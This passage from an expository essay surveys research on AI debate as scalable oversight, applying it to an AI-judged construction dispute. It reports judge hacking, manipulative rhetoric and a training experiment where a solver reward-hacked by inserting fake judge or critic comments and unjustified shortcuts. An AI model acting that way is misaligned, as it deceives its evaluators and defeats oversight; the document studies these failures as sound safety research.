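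*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest advocate claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. Both advocates can run the quick test, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. The rules require the honest advocate to challenge one interval, but it doesn't know which ones contain a factor. If it chooses wrongly, its opponent has a true claim to defend from then on. If the debate goes through five levels, with one false claim in ten at each, an honest advocate that guesses will pick the false claim every time in an average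 of one debate in 100,000.

In a construction dispute, the equivalent might be a delay analysis built on hundreds of assumptions, whose conclusion every engineer on the site knows is wrong. The client's advocate can object that the result is absurd but can't name the faulty assumption. If the judge counts this failure against the client, the side that obfuscates wins. If the judge distrusts every long argument in which the other side can't find a flaw, honest parties with complicated cases will lose too.

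### Rules that protect the honest side

Researchers have responded by changing the rules of debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the side making a claim to write out its whole argument in steps small enough for the judge to check. The opponent points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. A dishonest advocate who claims that an interval contains no factor must now show the division for every number in the interval, and could never finish if the number being factored is very large.

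The honest side therefore needs only enough computing power to write or read the full argument, and has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the judge's answers vary at random, the honest side still wins more often than not, and the two sides can repeat the debate and take the majority result.

The number of questions for the judge stays the same however long the argument is. When a language model drafts a long contract, for instance, a person would have to check only a small, fixed number of sentences. The drawback is that the whole argument has to be written out, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a significant sacrifice in their 2025 paper. Writing it out is also impossible when an expert's reasoning doesn't break down into steps that someone else could check.

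Their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, again lets the advocates skip most of the argument. One side, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other side, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high. The process repeats on that sub-claim, and the judge settles the last one. The prover wins or loses the amount by which the probability was off.

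Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still maintain that one must be false, so the whole claim fails. If the prover picks a sub-claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer profits from a flaw that nobody can find.

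The guarantee protects an honest prover better than an honest estimator. An honest prover with a suitable argument wins against an estimator with any amount of computing power. An honest estimator needs more computing power than a dishonest prover, and the proven bound on how much more grows roughly eightfold with each sub-claim added to a step. Even then, the estimator wins only on average over many questions, using a strategy that depends on the particular prover. The guarantee does not apply if the prover is dishonest and has a much stronger model than the estimator. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists designing protocols with tighter limits on computing power as an open problem.

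A suitable argument must also be stable, meaning that slight doubt about each sub-claim adds up to only slight doubt about the conclusion. Otherwise the estimator could defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on every sub-claim. An earlier version had an error in its definition of stability that affected the main theorem, and three of the co-authors found and corrected it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with random checks. Suppose the builder claims that rain stopped work on most of 99 days, and that the site log shows this for 66 of them. If he is wrong, rain stopped work on at most 49 days, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. The client's advocate doesn't need to know which ones, because checking one of the 66 at random gives it at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false entry.

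If the builder had claimed only 50 days, a single false entry would make him wrong, and a random check would probably miss it. The client's advocate can then object that the claim is too sensitive to small errors. If the claim's sensitivity is above a limit fixed in advance, the builder loses immediately.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number, *ρ*, which is about 4 for a two-thirds majority and 50 for the claim of 50 days. When a claim needs all of its sub-claims to be true, *ρ* is the number of sub-claims. The chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/*ρ* at each level, so after *d* levels it is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. The table shows the effect when each claim rests on 99 sub-claims and *ρ* is 4.

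| Levels | Statements at the bottom | Minimum chance that one run exposes a false claim | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 25% | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 6.3% | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1.6% | 191 |

Each run ends with one question to the judge, so three levels take up to 191 questions. That is a lot for a human arbitrator in a $40,000 dispute, but a language model could answer them cheaply. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if the only way to learn the judge's view is to ask. At this sensitivity, a method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 questions for three levels.

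In return, honesty becomes a dominant strategy on every individual question, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest builder, because the client's advocate picks at random and only has to understand how the claim depends on its parts. It doesn't help a dishonest client either, as long as the builder can answer every sub-question correctly and his argument is stable.

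If the opponent only has to pick at random, the judge might manage without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI has to convince the judge. Milgrom and Roberts similarly concluded that a suspicious judge can sometimes learn everything from one party.

### The judge's own errors

All of these protocols end with the judge answering a small question correctly. We can conclude much less if the judge can't check anything and must rely entirely on what the advocates say.

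In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) analyze competitive debate as cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's reward. An advocate's reward depends only on the verdict, and the verdict depends on what the judge reads. The builder's advocate therefore has the same reason to call the skylight watertight whether or not it leaks. If both advocates always say whatever suits their side, their messages carry no information and a sensible judge ignores them, so neither advocate gains by saying anything else. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it leaves the judge no better off than with no debate.

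Chen and colleagues prove that the incentive to win cannot by itself rule out this outcome. They note that this worst-case result is compatible with experiments in which debate helped the judge. A real judge can also do worse than with no debate, by believing confident claims it should have ignored. Chen and colleagues recommend rewarding both advocates for adding true information, but a builder and a client fighting over a fixed sum have little reason to accept such terms. Letting the judge check something is more practical. In the receipts example, reading one receipt is enough to make the advocates' rewards depend on the truth.

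A judge that can check the last step may still get it wrong. People have limited attention and strong prior beliefs, which UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists as sources of systematic error, and language models have biases of their own. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such errors could let a dishonest side win, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting these errors instead of by being right.

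Narrowing an argument to one step can make judge hacking easier, because the advocates influence which question the judge answers. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of small questions. A dishonest advocate may be able to break up its argument in 100 ways, each leading to a different final question. If its errors are scattered at random, there is a 63% chance that the judge will get at least one of these questions wrong. An advocate that has practised on a copy of the judge will be able to steer the debate towards a question the judge gets wrong.

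Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries as a remedy, and Irving and colleagues had already proposed majority votes. Three judges that each err independently on 1% of questions reach a wrong majority on about 0.03%. The dishonest advocate's chance of finding a usable question then falls from 63% to about 3%. If the three judges are copies of one model, they err on the same questions, and the chance stays at 63%.

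Carro and colleagues tested juries of three and seven language models on debates about little-known scientific developments. They instructed some judges beforehand to hold a true belief about the general topic and others to hold a false one. Increasing the jury from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the judges voted or deliberated. Deliberation raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member juries from 58% to 64% but did not help juries drawn from a single model. In the single-model juries of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and corrected a wrong one 9% of the time. In the diverse juries, the figures were 11% and 28%.

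These results give the proposal some support, but the diverse juries differed in both their models and their assigned personas, so either could explain the improvement. Carro and colleagues did not test majority votes by diverse juries. Voudouris, Witte and Akata are concerned about advocates that search for the jury's weak points, but the advocates in Carro and colleagues' study argued fixed statements and did not search for them.

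### The premises in the builder's dispute

Irving and colleagues contrast their game with legal argument, because their AIs choose what to argue for and may agree with each other. They hope that training will make both AIs honest. The client's advocate, by contrast, has to oppose the builder's claim even when it is right. The theorems still hold, since they require only that the honest side can win, whichever side that is. But one advocate now defends the worse case in every dispute, and an accurate verdict depends on the other refuting it.

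As in the contest models, an all-or-nothing verdict also encourages gambling, especially by the side that is behind. Irving and colleagues give the example of a losing Go player who starts a large fight, and they warn that misleading the judge can serve the same purpose.

Fixed positions do have the advantage of making it harder to lie successfully. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not otherwise see it. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won 89% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74% when the liar could change its story along the way. A court that makes each party state its position at the outset limits lying similarly.

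The builder's dispute also lacks the exchange that the theory relies on. Each side sends one submission, so neither can reply to the other or narrow the dispute to a single receipt. Each advocate can try to anticipate the other's claims, but any false claim it misses goes unanswered. To get the benefits of debate, the tribunal would have to add rounds, make each side break its claims into parts, and decide what follows when one part fails. In the 2018 game, refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. The builder, however, can argue that the new skylight extended the deadline and, failing that, that the client agreed to wait, so the client has to refute both.

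Copies of the same model are equally strong, but the builder and the client choose their own advocates. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an advocate that is too strong may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The later protocols reduce this danger only if the tribunal imposes their rules on both parties. These protocols also depend on an honest party being able to tell which of its own statements are true. A client whose free model misreads the contract may defend a false sub-claim in good faith and lose a case they should have won.

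Some facts cannot be established by any protocol. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. If the builder and the client remember an unrecorded phone call differently, the debate narrows to what was said, and the judge has nothing to check. The parties also need evidence that they cannot forge, as in the economic models of disclosure.

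It is debatable whether legal claims are stable enough for the newer protocols. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues name legal argument as an area where stability should hold, because its conclusions rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. But in the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas in contracts and laws. Both can be true because some legal claims are much more sensitive than others. A claim with four necessary elements, such as a contract, performance, a breach and a loss, has a sensitivity of 4, which is no worse than a two-thirds majority. A delay analysis in which 200 assumptions all have to hold has a sensitivity of 200.

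When a correct argument is too sensitive, the protocols reject it. The work on prover-estimator debate presents this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when the alternative is to trust a powerful AI's false answer. In a lawsuit, though, whoever has to prove the claim would wrongly lose. A builder who did lose 50 of the 99 days to rain would not be paid.

Many disputes depend on questions with no single right answer, such as whether a six-week delay was reasonable. Buhl and colleagues leave value judgments out of their argument for the safety of debate. In the formal models, the judge's answers to the small questions define the truth. This is harmless when the question is what a receipt says, but competent judges may disagree about whether a delay was reasonable. In such cases, debate at best produces the verdict that this particular judge would have reached after examining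 everything.

Finally, the judge may be unable to follow the step the debate arrives at. Irving and colleagues suggest that a person could settle a dispute about unfamiliar mathematics by checking only whether one statement follows from others that both sides accept, but they doubt that people do this reliably. A language model can handle more of the vocabulary than a person can, but its answer may still change at random or with the order of the submissions, as happened with Ayyagari's judges and with Suttle and Lillis's. Repeating the final question averages out the random changes but not the effect of order.

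## Experiments with known answers

Debate theory predicts that strong advocates on both sides will bring a judge closer to the truth if false claims are easier to refute than to defend. Researchers have tested this with questions whose answers they know. They assign one advocate the right answer and the other a wrong one, then count how often the judge picks the right one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears a single advocate, who argues for the right answer half of the time. Some studies also measure how well the judge does with no advocate.

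### Stories the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human advocates, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two advocates read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge, also human, could not read the story. Advocates could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge chose when to stop and received a small penalty for every extra round.

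The judges gave the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest advocate had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. With more skilled advocates, the first problem should become less common and the second more common. But when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate was no better than consultancy.

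In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the stories from the judge, but they used language models as advocates and varied how persuasive the advocates were. An advocate could write up to 32 drafts of each argument. A second model, which had not read the story either, estimated how likely each draft was to convince a judge, and the advocate submitted the one with the highest estimate. The builder's advocate does much the same when it tests drafts on a stand-in judge.

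The table shows how often judges were right when the advocates were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, each submitting the best of 16 drafts.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models. They rated each version's persuasiveness separately for arguing the right answer and for arguing the wrong one. Advocates were more persuasive with the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive advocates. When a version argued against a copy of itself, the judge was also more accurate if that version was more persuasive. Consultancy showed the opposite pattern, because extra drafts helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

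In the log-odds formula for the builder's case, equal efforts cancel out and leave the merits term unchanged. On these questions, the merits seem to have counted for more as both sides put in more effort and improved, perhaps because drafting turned up better evidence. The more persuasive advocates did use more genuine quotations and fewer invented ones.

But the design blocked several kinds of manipulation. A program compared every quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. At first the judge still gave invented quotations as much weight as genuine ones, so Khan and colleagues rewrote its instructions. They also limited the length of arguments, because the judge favored longer ones, and had it read every debate in both orders. Accuracy fell in a separate test without quotations, because advocates arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. A tribunal without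 these safeguards might gain less from persuasive advocates, or nothing.

The advocates were also poor at defending false answers. Those assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to, and Khan and colleagues worked hard on prompts to prevent this. They point out that developers had trained all of these models to be honest, so the results may not carry over to deceptive ones.

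### When the stronger advocate has the wrong answer

Accuracy rose with persuasiveness when the advocates were equal. The builder and the client may have unequal advocates, and the tournament gives some idea of what happens in that case.

Khan and colleagues list each advocate's win rate against its opponents, averaged over debates where it argued for the right answer and debates where it argued for the wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo, choosing among 32 drafts, won 81.9% of verdicts against GPT-3.5 Turbo, choosing among eight. Even if it won every time it argued for the right answer, it must have won about 64% of the time when it argued for the wrong one to reach that average. The judge was therefore right in at most 36% of the debates where GPT-4 Turbo argued for the wrong answer, and in at most 68% of all debates between the two.

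The same arithmetic works for any pair. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge in each of these matches.

| Stronger advocate | Weaker advocate | Stronger advocate's win rate | Its win rate with the wrong answer | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, revising after the best of 16 critiques | GPT-3.5 Turbo, one draft | 86.5% | at least 73% | at most 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best of 32 drafts | GPT-3.5 Turbo, best of 8 | 81.9% | at least 64% | at most 68% |
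| Claude 2.1, best of 4 drafts with 8 critiques | GPT-3.5 Turbo, best of 16 | 72.5% | at least 45% | at most 78% |

The true figures are probably worse for the judge, because a strong advocate sometimes loses even with the right answer. Suppose having the right answer helped an advocate as much in the second match as it did between two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, where the judge was right 76% of the time. By the log-odds formula, the stronger advocate would then win about 68% of the time with the wrong answer, and the judge would be right about 64% of the time.

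This large tilt appeared despite the verified quotations, the word limits and the reversal of order. Arguing for the truth helped, but in the first two matches being the stronger model helped more.

A more accurate judge did not reduce the tilt. Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to three judges. The GPT-4 Turbo advocate in the second row won 70% of verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% from Claude 2.1 and 82% from GPT-4 Turbo, which was the most accurate of the three when the advocates were equal. In the all-pay contest, too, an advantage in advocacy mattered more when the judge responded more reliably to the stronger case. But GPT-4 Turbo had also scored the drafts, so the pattern may instead have arisen because the advocates had in effect practised on that judge and not on the other two.

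### Judges that can see the evidence

A judge who can't read the story has to get the facts from the advocates, so almost any honest advocate will help. But the judge in the builder's dispute has the contract, the emails and the photographs.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared two situations using nine sets of questions. In three sets, only the advocates could read an accompanying article. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. The advocates were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of equal or lower ability.

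Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy throughout. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat having no advocates, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did even better when it could read the article. A tribunal that can give its judge the whole file should do so rather than rely on the parties to quote from it.

Debate helped the judges little when no information was hidden from them. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 became slightly more accurate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B was less accurate than when it answered alone, and so was Gemini 1.5 Pro when judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma, the weakest judge, could not make use of the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest, had nothing to learn from debaters as capable as itself. They add that developers mostly train models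 to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task.

Their tournament only partly reproduced Khan and colleagues' result. All five advocates were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. This advantage may have grown slightly as advocates became more persuasive on questions with hidden articles, but there was no clear trend on the other text questions. Choosing the best of four drafts raised an advocate's persuasiveness rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy, so on average the extra drafting on the two sides roughly cancelled out.

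Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 as less persuasive than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judges favored their own family of models. If so, a party could gain an advantage by choosing an advocate from the same developer as the judge.

Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the first advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen on its own. With no opponent, judges were about as likely to accept that answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but it also led them to reject some right ones.

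In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when the benefit is larger than the harm, using newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a copy of the same model, acting as critic, could agree or object. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct.

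Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by giving equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The table shows how many percentage points the score rose when they added a critic, and how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, instead of only summarizing what it had heard.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
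|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are not statistically significant, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Because the two conditions held or failed together, and there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not tell how much each one matters.

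Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and in the pairings that improved, later rounds changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts. This is encouraging for a procedure with few rounds, such as the builder's tribunal. But the critic had read the solution before replying, so the tribunal would probably have to let one side answer the other to get the same benefit.

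The critic was also free to agree, so the fact that it objected was informative. The judge in the builder's dispute would learn nothing from the mere fact that the client's advocate objected, and would have to rely more on the content of the objection.

### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues' 2026 jury study also tested individual judges, both human and AI. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after each debate, so the study shows whether the advocates changed the judges' minds and in which direction.

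About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. One was that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, which makes it hard to accept a true statement about how the United States regulated them. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

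The judges who had heard a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time, but 75% of those who were at least 85% confident afterward were right. Only 28% of verdicts reached that level of confidence. A tribunal might use such a threshold to decide which cases need further review.

The results for AI judges were mixed. The table covers judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
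|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma 3 4B's fall are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall just misses significance, and its accuracy fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Equal advocacy clearly did not cancel out for Gemma, which was right nearly three-quarters of the time on its own but slightly less than half the time after hearing two equally strong advocates.

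Carro and colleagues think the larger models had little to gain because they already knew most of the answers from their training. Khan and colleagues' judges could not have known what happened in a story they had never read. A private contract dispute is like the hidden stories in that no model has seen the file before. But once the judge has the file, it can form its own view before reading the submissions, as the judges did here.

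When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a true or false belief as a judge, debate tended to push it further toward that belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. The judges were told both to keep their assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so these figures may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

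Combining several verdicts helped people more than models. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges and counted their votes, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards. Votes weighted by confidence improved from 46% to 65%. Discussion among the judges added no further improvement. Panels of AI judges that voted did not improve significantly with the debate, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

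Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge debates about stories it couldn't read. Running it several times on the same debate, with some randomness, and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

### Advocates that argue against their own view

The measured advantage of the truth may arise because true answers are easier to support with evidence, as in the theory, or because models argue less well for answers they take to be false. In most of these experiments, the advocates knew the right answer, so both explanations predict the same result.

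Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated belief from truth by using moral dilemmas and contested questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models for their view of each question five times and again in different words, and kept only the 145 of 300 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated each other, each arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

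All four models were more persuasive in debates when they argued for the side that matched their own view. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, read on their own and without knowing which side that model favored, it rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions might explain some of this. On a given question, Haiku chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If models from different developers tend to share moral views, an advocate that argues for its own view is usually arguing for the judge's view too. The study used only one judge, so it cannot rule this out.

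Either way, if both parties use the same model and its assessment of the file favours the client, the client gets the better advocate. If that assessment is correct, this makes a correct verdict more likely. If the model has misread the contract, the error weakens the builder's submission, and a judge from the same model family may make the same mistake. Training that rewards an advocate only for winning might remove the difference in quality between the two advocates, along with whatever part of the truth's advantage depends on it.

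The verdicts also depended heavily on which model was arguing. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its verdicts in these debates, averaged over both sides of each question. The questions have no right answer, so we cannot call any of these verdicts wrong.

Carro and colleagues also compared debates in which both advocates wrote at the same time with debates in which the second could read the first one's argument before replying. The judge favored the second advocate in five of the six pairings. Elasky and colleagues' results support letting one party answer the other, but this would give that party an advantage unless the tribunal corrects for it. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats. This doesn't rule out an advantage for the second speaker, which might not lower average accuracy if the correct side speaks second half the time.

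### Manipulation by one side

The experiments so far asked advocates to be persuasive but let them choose how, so the transcripts mix evidence, reasoning and rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) changed the rhetoric while keeping the facts of the case the same.

Liu and colleagues took four detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, over six turns. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: using the influence of whatever the reader hears first, making the arguments longer, adding logical fallacies, or adding professional-sounding jargon. This produced 64 manipulated dialogues, alongside four plain ones. Each of 369 people read one dialogue and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for the right answer.

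Manipulation moved verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), giving that side a win rate of about 58.6% against an opponent that didn't. The effect could help either side, since Liu and colleagues applied manipulation equally often to accusations of the real culprit and of the innocent suspect.

The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study therefore shows that the techniques work as a set, but not which ones work individually. The longer versions also added a supporting reason, so the effect of length may not be purely rhetorical.

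Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated dialogue to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and they regenerated the dialogues that failed. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of a first attempt at such rhetoric. They may be a fairer estimate for an advocate that tests its drafts, because the builder's advocate also discards whatever fails to move its stand-in judge. Although the dialogues were chosen for their effect on models, they also worked on people.

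Readers who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than other readers did (48% of the time compared with 63%). Noticing manipulation may protect people from it, but people may also be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected, since Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't establish that telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence would help.

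Readers were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But the order was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the pair where that side spoke second may just have been harder.

Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments and left the other side's text as it was in the plain dialogue, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacies or asked what the jargon meant. The 8.6 points therefore measure how much manipulation gains when it goes unanswered, as it would in the builder's dispute.

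### What a direct test of cancellation would need

Most of the accuracy figures in these experiments come from debates between copies of the same model, which limits how well they apply to the builder's case, where the builder's and the client's advocates may be unequal. The tournaments did pair different models, but mainly to rank the advocates, so they provide less detail about the judge's errors.

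The other gap is that Liu and colleagues never manipulated both sides of the same dialogue. Effects of 8.6 points for one side and 8.6 for the other may well average to zero, but manipulation cancels out only if each individual verdict is the same as it would have been without it.

Suppose a judge decides 100 disputes between builders and clients on plain submissions. If only the builders manipulate, nine verdicts switch from the client to the builder. If only the clients do, nine others switch from the builder to the client. When both manipulate and their rhetoric is equally effective in all 18 of those cases, all 100 verdicts are the same as on plain submissions. But if each side's rhetoric works only in its own nine cases, 18 verdicts remain changed, even though the average shift is zero in both scenarios.

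A direct test would put the same disputes before the same judge in four versions: neither advocate manipulates, only the builder's does, only the client's does, or both do. The experimenter would compare the first and last versions case by case, allowing for order effects and the judge's inconsistency. Further runs could let each side reply, to test whether an opponent that spots the manipulation can undo it.

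People are hard to test this way because nobody can judge the same mystery twice with a fresh mind. Liu and colleagues planned for only five readers per manipulated dialogue, too few to establish how any single dialogue changed the verdict. A language model does not retain earlier runs unless someone includes them in its input, so an experimenter can give it all four versions as often as needed. Khan and colleagues came close to this when they increased the number of drafts for both copies of a model at once. They reported how often the judge was right at each level of persuasiveness, but not how many of its verdicts changed.

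## Training experiments with both sides optimized against one judge

Most of the advocates in the experiments so far wrote from a prompt or chose the best of several drafts, and carried nothing over to the next case. A company that brings hundreds of similar disputes before the same AI judge could train its advocate on the verdicts, so that it learns to write more of whatever has won before. Experiments that train AI advocates are therefore the closest laboratory match to this situation.

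The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the judge scores each one. A program then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of problems. This process reinforces whatever scores well, so if the judge tends to accept a certain kind of bad argument, the model will use it more often. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

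### A solver with and without a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without an opponent. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

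In the one-sided version, the judge read each solution and gave eight separate verdicts, and the solver's reward was the share that accepted its answer. In the two-sided version, the same model trained simultaneously as the solver and as a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short reply before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

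When only the solver was optimized against the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained passages disguised as comments from the judge or the critic. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and relied on unjustified shortcuts. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

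The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. With the critic, it then stayed near its peak. A solver rewarded for matching the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the stability. Stability matters because, without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

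They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no connection to the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the correct ones it rejects, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects and *FP* the wrong ones it accepts. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

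The table uses invented figures for three judges, each of which reads 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Exploited by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Exploited by the critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 |

The second judge is still right 72% of the time, but only because it accepts nearly everything and most solutions are correct. Its low MCC reflects how poorly it now distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. The MCC also falls when the critic exploits the judge, as in the third row.

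In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily in one-sided training and stayed stable for much longer with a critic. So on average, verdicts continued to follow the merits while both sides optimized. This doesn't show that manipulation cancelled out in individual cases, because the solver's answers changed as it learned, and there was no fixed set of cases on which to compare verdicts before and after.

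Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison was also uneven, because they trained the two-sided version with a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. At any given step, the solver had therefore been optimized less against the judge, which may explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

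### The critic's word limit

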